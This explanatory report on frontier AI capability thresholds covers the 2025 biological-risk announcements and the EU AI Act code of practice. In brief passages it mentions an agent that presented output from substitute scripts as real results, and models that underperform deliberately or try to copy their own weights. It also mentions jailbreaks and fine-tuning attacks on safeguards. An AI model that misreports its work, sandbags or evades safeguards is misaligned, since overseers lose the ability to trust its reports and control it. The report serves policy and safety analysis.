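# How regulators responded after AI developers reported reaching dangerous capability thresholds

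## What is a dangerous capability threshold, and which did developers report reaching in 2025?

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer defines in advance and promises to meet with stronger safeguards. For example, a developer may promise to guard a model more closely once the model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The companies that build the most capable models publish these promises, along with their tests and safeguards, in documents generally called frontier AI frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, has a Frontier Safety Framework.

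At first these promises concerned models that did not yet exist. Between May and August 2025 all three companies released models that they treated as though they might have crossed a threshold for biological or chemical weapons, though none claimed proof that its model had done so. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since attached legal duties to frameworks that were originally voluntary, and the White House took its own measures in 2026. In July 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which was an early test of the new rules. Judging whether those rules responded to the 2025 announcements, and whether they came in time, first requires knowing what the companies reported.

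### How a threshold works

A threshold starts from a threat. The developer works out who might misuse a model, what harm that person could do and which steps usually defeat such people, and then writes down how much help would be too much. For the gravest harms this work has centred on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or CBRN for short. The definitions that applied in mid-2025 appear in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). (A system card or model card is the document in which a developer reports a new model's tests and limits.)

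| Developer | Threshold | What a model at the threshold could do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN-3, which calls for the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) | Significantly assist people with a basic scientific or technical background in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons |
| OpenAI | High capability, biological and chemical | Meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm |
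| Google DeepMind | CBRN Uplift Level 1 | Significantly assist an actor with few resources, so that the actor's ability to cause a mass-casualty event rises substantially |

None of these definitions contains a number. They all depend on how much better a person does at the harmful task with the model than without it, a difference called uplift. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already owns the textbook. For that reason Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, a group that studies such risks, compared people who had both the internet and a model with people who had the internet alone. Anthropic measured success against a baseline of what people could do with the tools of 2023, and Google DeepMind used a baseline of a world without generative AI. With either baseline, a model can still count as dangerous even if a rival's model is already just as helpful.

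In the system card for its Claude 4 models, Anthropic divided its tests for dangerous capabilities into two kinds. Any dangerous model should pass a rule-out test, so a model that fails one is probably safe. A rule-in test sets a higher bar, and a model that passes it has shown the dangerous ability itself. Rule-in tests usually need human volunteers and are much harder to run, so most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. Testers often use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse, because refusals can hide what a model knows. Even then, OpenAI cautioned, the results give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, because better prompting or longer runs might reveal more.

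Under this arrangement, a model can score too high for the rule-out tests to clear it without being shown to be dangerous. For one set of long virology tasks, Anthropic had decided that a score below 50% would clear the model, a score above 80% would count as ruling the danger in, and anything in between would call for more evaluation.

In their 2025 announcements, all three companies chose precautionary activation, which means applying a threshold's safeguards because the developer cannot rule out that the model has crossed it. Anthropic's launch announcement described its policy as requiring the higher safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below one. On that reading, Anthropic must show that a model is far enough below the threshold before it can go without the safeguards. The same announcement also said the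 policy "allows" this step, which fits a little awkwardly with calling it a requirement. Google DeepMind added a further margin. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* sets an alert threshold below the critical level for its regular "early warning evaluations", so that the company knows when a model may be getting close.

Laws often rely on a cruder threshold, the amount of computation used to train a model. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, and training a leading model takes more than 10^25 of them. A developer can count FLOP before running any safety tests, but the total doesn't directly measure whether a model could help someone grow a virus.

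### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It had released every earlier Claude model under ASL-2, a baseline that includes training the model to refuse dangerous weapons requests and defending against opportunistic theft. Perrigo (2025) in TIME called the launch the first real test of the policy in which Anthropic pledged in 2023 to hold back certain models until it had measures that could constrain them.

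Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether the model's capabilities required ASL-3, but could not rule it out. It could rule out ASL-4, the next level, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, stayed under ASL-2.

Anthropic also made this decision before it had much of the evidence. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet earlier in the year, it decided to apply stronger protections to its next top model whether or not tests showed a need for them, partly to have the protections ready and partly to start finding their faults. Later testing supported the decision, with some outside experts reporting that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

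The test closest to the wording of the threshold was a controlled trial, which Anthropic ran with participants from two contracting firms. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps. Plans from the control group scored 25% on average (±13 points), those written with Sonnet 4 scored 42% (±11), and those written with Opus 4 scored 63% (±13). Uplift here is the ratio of the averages:

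uplift = average score with the model ÷ average score without it

For Opus 4 Anthropic reported 2.53, for Sonnet 4 1.70, and for the older Sonnet 3.7, regraded with the same rubric, 1.53.

Anthropic's threat analysis had set out that an uplift of 2.8 or less in this trial would keep risk at acceptable levels, and that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out ASL-3. The small size of the trial supports that judgment. If the ±13 points describe the spread among individual participants, then with about nine people in a group, the ratio has a standard error of roughly 0.5, and the true value could well be above 2.8. However, every participant's plan contained critical failures, including those written with the model's help.

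The remaining biology tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72 on the two long virology tasks, counting several attempts at each. The first score is above the 80% threshold for ruling the danger in, though Anthropic wrote only that the results increased its level of concern. The model beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and far below the 27 that would have counted as a warning. No model completed the whole of a test that involved designing genetic material and getting it past DNA suppliers' screening. The older Sonnet 3.7 had already passed the expert average of 22.1% on a virology troubleshooting benchmark, so the test could no longer distinguish between models. After three days of conversations, Deloitte's specialists saw substantially increased risk in some parts of the path to a weapon, but also errors that would have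 stopped many real attempts.

The threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but nearly all of this evidence concerned biology, and in practice only biological risk triggered the threshold. Anthropic ran no chemical tests itself and relied on analysis by the British and American government testing institutes. For nuclear and radiological risks, it relied on a partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, and it does not publish the results.

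One of the two halves of ASL-3 covers deployment. It aims to stop users from getting dangerous help from the model, especially through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats a system's defences. Anthropic placed separate language models, called Constitutional Classifiers, around Claude to read what users type and what the model writes, and to block a narrow range of harmful content as it appears. It trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless exchanges. At launch they covered only biological weapons. Slower monitoring supplements the classifiers, and a bounty programme pays researchers who report a universal jailbreak. Vetted scientific users can obtain exemptions. The safeguards are not meant to block single facts that anyone can look up, because the experts Anthropic consulted thought the danger lay in long, repeated assistance. Anthropic's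 own testing had already found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which it says it fixed.

The security half protects the model's weights, the numbers that store everything the model has learned. A thief who copied them could run the model without safeguards. Anthropic counted more than 100 new controls. An employee who wants access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and limits on outgoing data slow the copying of such large files, which makes it easier to notice. The standard covers criminal hackers, terrorist groups and ordinary insiders. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, as well as sophisticated insiders, on the view that a model at this level would add little to what they can already do.

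### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

Eight weeks later, on 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses websites, runs code and carries out multi-step tasks for its user. It was the first product OpenAI classified as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, but that it had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". It reasoned that earlier models were already close to the threshold, that each new one had improved a little, and that several small improvements could together take a model past the threshold even if none looked alarming alone.

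The most quoted result came from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent. SecureBio's World-Class Biology benchmark is a set of questions that few scientists can answer, and SecureBio picked ten that depend mainly on searching the literature thoroughly. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

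SecureBio had chosen these ten partly because o3 usually got them wrong, so o3's low score on them was expected. On the benchmark as a whole, o3 scored about 44%, according to SecureBio figures in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The comparison does support SecureBio's explanation that the agent did better where a task rewarded finding and combining many sources, and about as well as o3 elsewhere. On 25 questions from the virology troubleshooting benchmark, the agent answered the ones o3 could answer and missed the hard ones. On two further benchmarks it scored below o3, though the product's behaviour had apparently changed during testing. In another task it failed to install biological design software, wrote substitute scripts, and presented their output as real results.

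OpenAI also gave seven biosecurity experts three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of the model. They rated its average success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. The High threshold concerns novices, but the experts expected the model to be most helpful to people who already had laboratory experience, such as graduate students. They thought a lack of practical skill and judgement would still hold beginners back. The model also still made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

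OpenAI did run a test with novices. Contractors with scientific training outside biology took two one-hour quizzes on producing known biological agents. They could use search engines and other ordinary resources for both quizzes, and ChatGPT agent for only one. For one biological agent, the average score was 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. For the other, it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with. The study had enough participants to detect a large effect, which OpenAI defined as 0.6 standard deviations, and found none. It could have missed a moderate effect.

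These figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 2.53. Anthropic's participants used a model with its safeguards removed, which is the right way to measure capability. OpenAI's novices used a pre-release version of the product, and the company reported the result as a test of its safeguards. A low score in that test could equally mean that the model has little relevant knowledge or that it has a great deal but its safeguards withhold it.

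The safeguards were broadly similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to give no detailed, actionable help on biology that could be used for good or harm. Two systems also check all of the agent's traffic. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judges whether the content is dangerous. On deliberately hard examples, the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous ones, and about a third of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI bans users who seek weapons help, and in extreme cases may inform the police. Before launch, sixteen testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety tried to break the defences. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk, and the company either fixed the weakness or decided on review that the content was permissible. British government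 testers found more attacks, which OpenAI also patched. The card covers protection against theft of the model's weights in much less detail than Anthropic's report, mostly listing general categories.

On 7 August OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated its reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, as High too. Its claim was even weaker this time. OpenAI repeated that it had no definitive evidence, said the model "remains on the cusp" of the capability, and explained that it applied the label primarily "to ensure organizational readiness for future updates". SecureBio's scores gave it little basis for a stronger claim.

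| Benchmark (SecureBio's results, percent correct) | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4 | 42.0 | 22.6 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7 | 58.3 | 30.8 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0 | 49.2 | 32.4 |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6 | 44.1 | not given |

OpenAI had released o3 in April without a High classification. Four months later it gave that classification to a model with much the same biology scores. OpenAI may have grown more cautious about capabilities its models already had, or it may have been wrong not to classify o3 as High. In either case, the date on which a company reports reaching a threshold depends partly on its own judgement and may not coincide with a jump in what its models can do.

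### An early warning at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's announcement drew less attention. On 1 August 2025, six days before GPT-5's release, Google DeepMind published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that pursues several lines of reasoning at once. The company reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1. It could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level itself, and said that settling this would take further study.

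The model's multiple-choice scores had risen, but the company relied mainly on expert judgement. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios from the position of someone with few resources, then estimated how much the model would raise that person's chances of success and how much time it would save. They saw substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Interim results from outside testers were less alarming. The model gave specific and sometimes usable answers, but with errors that only an expert would notice. The company launched the model with interventions to block dangerous answers, automated and human monitoring, and the ability to disable accounts.

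Google DeepMind withdrew the warning three months later. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, stated that later analysis had confirmed Deep Think was below the critical level. In the meantime, the company had revised its framework so that the threshold depended more on whether a model would add to expected real-world harm at a severe scale, and less on capability alone. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that outscored Deep Think on part of a biology benchmark, did not trigger even the alert under the revised framework, although the company kept mitigations in place. It is hard to tell from the published results how much of the change in verdict came from better evidence and how much from the revised threshold.

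### What outside analysts made of the tests

Three weeks after the Opus 4 launch, Ho and Berg (2025) published the fullest outside examination, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, for the research group Epoch AI. They reviewed the published biology tests of eight developers and concluded that the tests do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They also concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3.

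The two conclusions are compatible because low benchmark scores are more informative than high ones. A model that does badly on a question-and-answer benchmark probably adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because benchmarks leave out so much of what makes laboratory work hard. By mid-2025 models were passing expert scores on most of the public benchmarks, so the results could no longer offer reassurance, but they didn't prove danger either. A company that had promised to act unless it could rule out the danger therefore had to act, while one that had promised to act only on proof could have carried on as before.

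Ho and Berg's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. Anthropic's trial used a cutoff of 5 times uplift. The control group scored 25%, so a fivefold score would be 125%, and Ho and Berg could not tell from the system card whether the scale goes that high. If it stops at 100%, no model could have reached the fivefold ratio, however dangerous it was. They accept that some details would be risky to publish, but the range of a scoring scale is hardly one of them. They also noted that developers have an incentive to test lightly or report little, because a positive finding brings costly safeguards. Ho and Berg put more trust in tests by outsiders.

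Sceptics of the danger argue that the real obstacles are physical, including the manual skill that people acquire only by doing experiments, known as somatic tacit knowledge, and access to equipment that is expensive and hard to buy unnoticed. Anthropic's trial graded written plans and OpenAI's novices took written quizzes, so neither tested these obstacles directly. Anthropic conceded that text-based trials are much weaker proxies for real events, and that it did not know how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world. Ho and Berg thought the sceptics probably overstated the importance of manual skill, since expert virologists do not single it out above other barriers, but they agreed that only trials in a working laboratory could answer the objection. By November, Google DeepMind was citing preliminary results from one such trial, which an outside laboratory ran with novices.

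Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, took a firmer line than the company's system card. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, a Fortune report (Nolan, 2025), quotes him as writing on social media that the risk was "very real". He argued that materials are less of a barrier for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so safety depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill, and that a ChatGPT agent without safeguards could narrow the gap in knowledge. The sceptics dispute this premise. Barak, too, acknowledged that nobody could say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm.

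Biosecurity specialists were more interested in whether the safeguards would work. Teran, a consultant at the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised OpenAI in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* for classifying the model as High without waiting for definitive evidence. Teran then listed what remained unknown, including how well the filters would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet the researchers given fuller access, and how quickly it could catch someone determined to misuse the system. OpenAI's pre-launch tests provide some evidence about resistance to jailbreaks, but only months of use could show how quickly the company catches determined misusers.

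These doubts all concern companies that published something. Four of the eight developers that Ho and Berg examined (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had, as far as they could find, released no information about whether they tested for biological risk, so the absence of a reported crossing at those companies was not evidence that their models were safer. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven developers, listed only Anthropic as having run a human uplift trial, though Ho and Berg mention an earlier one on Meta's Llama 3.

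### The law in May 2025

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, no law in force in the United States or the European Union required a developer to report that a model had crossed a capability threshold, or to do anything about it. The closest American rule had been President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked four months earlier, on 20 January 2025. The order had directed companies training models with more than 10^26 FLOP to report to the federal government and share the results of their safety tests. Its duties depended on computation rather than capability, and it did not require companies to act on a bad result.

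The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its obligations for general-purpose models did not apply until 2 August 2025. California's governor vetoed one frontier AI bill in September 2024 and did not sign its successor, SB 53, until September 2025. Under existing general consumer-protection law, a company that publicly promises safeguards and then omits them may face a claim for deception, but a developer that had promised nothing would not have faced such a claim.

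Anthropic was therefore bound only by its own policy, which it had written and could amend. It reserved the right to return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further study showed that the model was below the threshold, and it needed no regulator's consent to do so. In July xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any safety information, and testers soon found that the model would give detailed instructions for making nerve agents, according to *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but it had not published the results, and no statute then in force required it to.

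## What does the EU code of practice require for the most capable models?

On 2 August 2025, ten weeks after Anthropic activated ASL-3, the EU's AI Act began to impose duties on developers of the most capable models. The Act sets out those duties in a few sentences, and a voluntary code of practice expands them into detailed steps. Independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Following the code is one accepted way to show compliance with the Act, but the Act binds every company that puts such a model on the EU market, whether or not it has signed the code.

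### The binding duties

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable of these models, for example to public health or public security. The Commission's examples included a model that lowers the barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, according to a press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

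The central provision, in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, places four duties on a provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the market. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using the model. It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The provision does not define a dangerous capability or list safeguards that a provider must apply when a model reaches one.

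Whether a developer has these duties depends mostly on how much computation it used to train its model. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission starts to treat a language model as general-purpose. Training with 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), and only a handful of companies did it. The Commission has since put the 10^25 threshold under review, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

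Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model passes the computing threshold or it becomes known that the model will pass it. The two weeks can start before training ends because developers allocate computing power for a large training run in advance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* (a recital is an explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law). The provider writes to a dedicated AI Office address and may attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk category. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and the provider must then wait six months before asking it to reconsider.

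The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. The scope of this exclusion became disputed in 2026. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* extends the rules to internal use of a model in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

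### The framework and the provider's own tiers

The code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, while its third chapter, Safety and Security, applies only to those with systemic risk. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out ten commitments for providers of these models, starting with a written Safety and Security Framework. This resembles the frontier AI frameworks the companies already had, but the code prescribes its contents. The provider must describe its risk tiers, why it chose them and which safeguards each would require. It must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It must also disclose whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to proceed with a model.

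A provider must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It may change the framework later, as Google DeepMind did in 2025 when it revised its CBRN threshold, but it must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version. At least once a year, it must check whether it has followed its framework and record any lapses.

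The framework must show who in the company is responsible for these risks. The code describes one arrangement that counts as sufficient, in which a board committee oversees the process, the executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks, an executive with no such commercial role monitors them, and an audit function checks the whole arrangement. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published more than a year after the code, focuses on how to define these roles because they most needed clarification.

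With a framework in place, the provider identifies the risks that its model could pose. It must always consider four:

- help with CBRN attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers

The developer must also look for other risks and write scenarios of how each risk might come about. It must then test the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, in numbers or in words such as "moderate". The code suggests several test methods, including human uplift studies like Anthropic's trial of Opus 4, but does not require any particular one.

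The code is stricter about the quality of the tests. Testers have to draw out as much ability as a relevant attacker could and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Where appropriate, they should have access to a version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. The provider must later tell the AI Office how it scored each test and supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Those details would probably have settled Ho and Berg's question about whether Anthropic's scoring scale could reach a fivefold uplift, but only for the AI Office, since the public receives at most a summary.

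The code lets each provider decide how much risk is too much by defining its own risk tiers, within some limits. Each tier must be measurable and defined by what a model can do, and the provider must include at least one tier that its model has not reached. For the four compulsory risks, the provider cannot replace tiers with another criterion. It must also justify how its tiers keep risk acceptable, and apply them with a safety margin that allows for weak tests, later gains in ability and safeguards that fail.

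The margin has much the same effect as the "cannot rule out" rule in the companies' own policies. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was below Anthropic's limit of 2.8. If the standard error was roughly 0.5, adding a margin of one standard error would raise the uplift to about 3.0, above the limit. But the provider also chooses the size of the margin, which only has to be "appropriate".

A company that set its tiers very high would have to defend them to the AI Office, which sees the full justification. The AI Office can still find the tiers inadequate, because following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The framework must also be "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond accepted best practice among providers. Tiers much looser than those of rival companies would be hard to defend under that standard, but the standard would offer little protection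 if every company loosened its tiers.

A provider may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, individually and together. Otherwise it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself and does not need the AI Office's approval before release.

### Safeguards, outside evaluators and the Model Report

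Providers can choose from safety measures listed in the code, including filtering training data, checking user inputs and model outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages. The measures they choose must withstand jailbreaks and attempts to remove the model's restraints by retraining it, known as fine-tuning attacks.

The provider must state which attackers its security measures are meant to stop. These must include outside groups without state backing, which the code's glossary describes as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. They must also include insiders, including senior researchers and the model itself if it tries to copy its own weights. Anthropic's 2025 ASL-3 standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, so the code appears to require more protection against them. These security commitments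 do not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download.

Providers must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model in addition to testing it themselves, with two exceptions. A provider may skip outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. It may also go ahead if it searches early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable, but it must then treat the missing evidence as extra uncertainty.

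A reference model is one that has already completed the code's process, or one that was on the market before the code was published on 10 July 2025. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could therefore qualify without any assessment under the code, provided OpenAI had no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. GPT-5's reasoning version outperformed o3 in biology on only one benchmark, by 3.5 points. To use the exception for biology, OpenAI would have had to argue that this gain was immaterial and that nothing else about the new model materially increased the risk. That case is arguable even though OpenAI had classified the new model as High, which suggests that the exception could be generous to companies whose early models were already capable.

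After release, the provider must give an adequate number of independent researchers free access, normally including access to a version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow its conditions, and it usually may not delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

The provider records all of this in a Model Report, which it should send to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report explains why the provider considers the risks acceptable, what would invalidate that reasoning, what the tests showed, and how the provider expects to develop the model over the next six months. It includes any available reports from outside evaluators. A provider acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends the core justification without delay. It must update the report when something undermines that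 justification, and generally every six months for its most capable models. The provider publishes a summarised version only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

### Reporting serious incidents

The deadline for a first report depends on the harm. It runs from the day the provider learns, or suspects with "reasonable likelihood", that its model was directly or indirectly involved.

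| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the provider's response. Until the incident is resolved, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks. It must then submit a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of the resolution. Samwald and colleagues added that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, presumably so that companies would not hesitate to file one. A near miss, where a serious incident could have happened but did not, triggers none of these deadlines,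 although it can require the provider to revise its Model Report.

### A model that reaches its own biological-weapons tier

Suppose a provider trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and plans to release it on 1 December. The provider's framework has three tiers for biological weapons. A first-tier model offers little more help than a search engine. A second-tier model significantly helps a novice produce a known agent, and a third-tier model helps experts produce something worse. All the provider's earlier models are in the first tier.

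The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of settling its training budget and confirms its framework within the next four weeks. Halfway through training, an automated test shows virology scores climbing quickly, so the provider assesses the model in more depth. It runs a trial with novices on a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and gives an outside biosecurity group the same version for 20 business days. The results fall just short of the second tier, but once the provider applies its safety margin, it can no longer treat the model as safely below that tier.

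The provider can still release a model that reaches the second tier, but it first has to install the safeguards its framework assigned to that tier, for example classifiers for biological questions and tighter control of the weights. It then asks testers to break them and repeats the assessment. If the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin, it can release the model on 1 December and give the AI Office its Model Report by that date. If testers still have a jailbreak that reliably extracts weapons advice, the provider has to hold the model back, or perhaps limit it to vetted users, until it can show that the risk is acceptable.

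The provider's models have not yet reached the third tier, so the framework still meets the rule about keeping a tier in reserve, but the provider must now forecast when a future model will reach it. If somebody publishes a new jailbreak in January that defeats the classifiers, the provider must revise its report and repeat the assessment. Anthropic took many of these steps voluntarily with Opus 4. The code would mainly have added requirements to send a full report to a regulator and to keep justifying the release afterwards.

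### Who signed, and what the others must do

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Of the four developers for which Ho and Berg found no published information about biological testing, Mistral and xAI have accepted the code's safety commitments, and Alibaba and DeepSeek have not.

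A company that doesn't sign the code isn't bound by its specific commitments, but it must still meet the Act's four duties for any model with systemic risk that it places on the EU market. Under Article 55, it has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright. The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that demonstrate compliance in other ways. In its July 2025 guidelines, it suggested that companies outside the code compare their measures with the code's, and warned that they might receive more requests for information.

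### Objections from both sides

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced in July 2025 that Meta would not sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The complaint about scope has some basis, since Article 55 does not mention board committees, forecasts of future capabilities or compulsory outside evaluators. But the drafters tied each commitment to an article of the Act, and wrote in the recitals that effort should be proportionate to risk and that alternative methods with equal or better results deserve recognition. Because Meta can comply with the Act in another way, its objection applies more strongly to the Commission using the code as an unofficial standard than to the code itself.

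Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets. To protect trade secrets, the AI Office must keep what it receives confidential, and companies can remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries they publish. xAI objected mainly to the copyright provisions and others outside the safety chapter. The drafters let smaller companies write less detailed reports and offered them help from the AI Office.

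Much of the chapter would also have been familiar to the largest developers. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the measures in the code's third draft with leading companies' voluntary commitments and practices. By the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were already testing versions of their models that didn't refuse requests, bringing in outside testers and publishing frameworks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the final chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might influence expectations elsewhere.

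For people worried mainly about catastrophe, the code's weakness is that the company judges its own model. The company sets the tiers, picks the margin, chooses the outside evaluators and decides whether to release, while the AI Office may see the full evidence only when the model is already on sale. The code invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, and under the code every measure should be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. This gives a determined regulator grounds to reject a self-serving justification after the fact, but no way to stop a release in advance when the company has persuaded itself that the risk is acceptable.

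Such a system also needs a regulator with enough experts to read long technical reports promptly. In October 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the Commission over the pace of enforcement and the resources devoted to it.

### When the duties and powers began

The Act's provisions began to apply in stages. The current dates for general-purpose models are in Eduverse's copy of the amended text, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, and in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

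| Date | What applies to general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Providers' duties, including those for systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission powers to demand information, obtain access to models, order recalls and impose fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

For the first year, therefore, the duties were law, but the Commission could not fine providers for ignoring them. The AI Office quickly used its new powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

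Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those powers began, and delayed many of the Act's other rules. Obligations for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices, moved to December 2027 or August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The dates for general-purpose models did not change, and the law firm Steptoe told clients that the existing obligations for these models had not been suspended or delayed.

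The amendments did change the code's legal position a little. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed the Commission's power to approve such codes by a formal implementing act. The Commission instead publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate. Legislators explained that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity, so a signatory cannot assume that signing proves compliance. The regulation also widened the AI Office's authority over products that companies build on their own models and required the EU to give the office adequate resources.

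The Act's transitional rule gives developers until August 2027 to bring models into compliance if they were released before the duties began on 2 August 2025. This covers Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, but not GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August.

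## What does California's frontier transparency law require?

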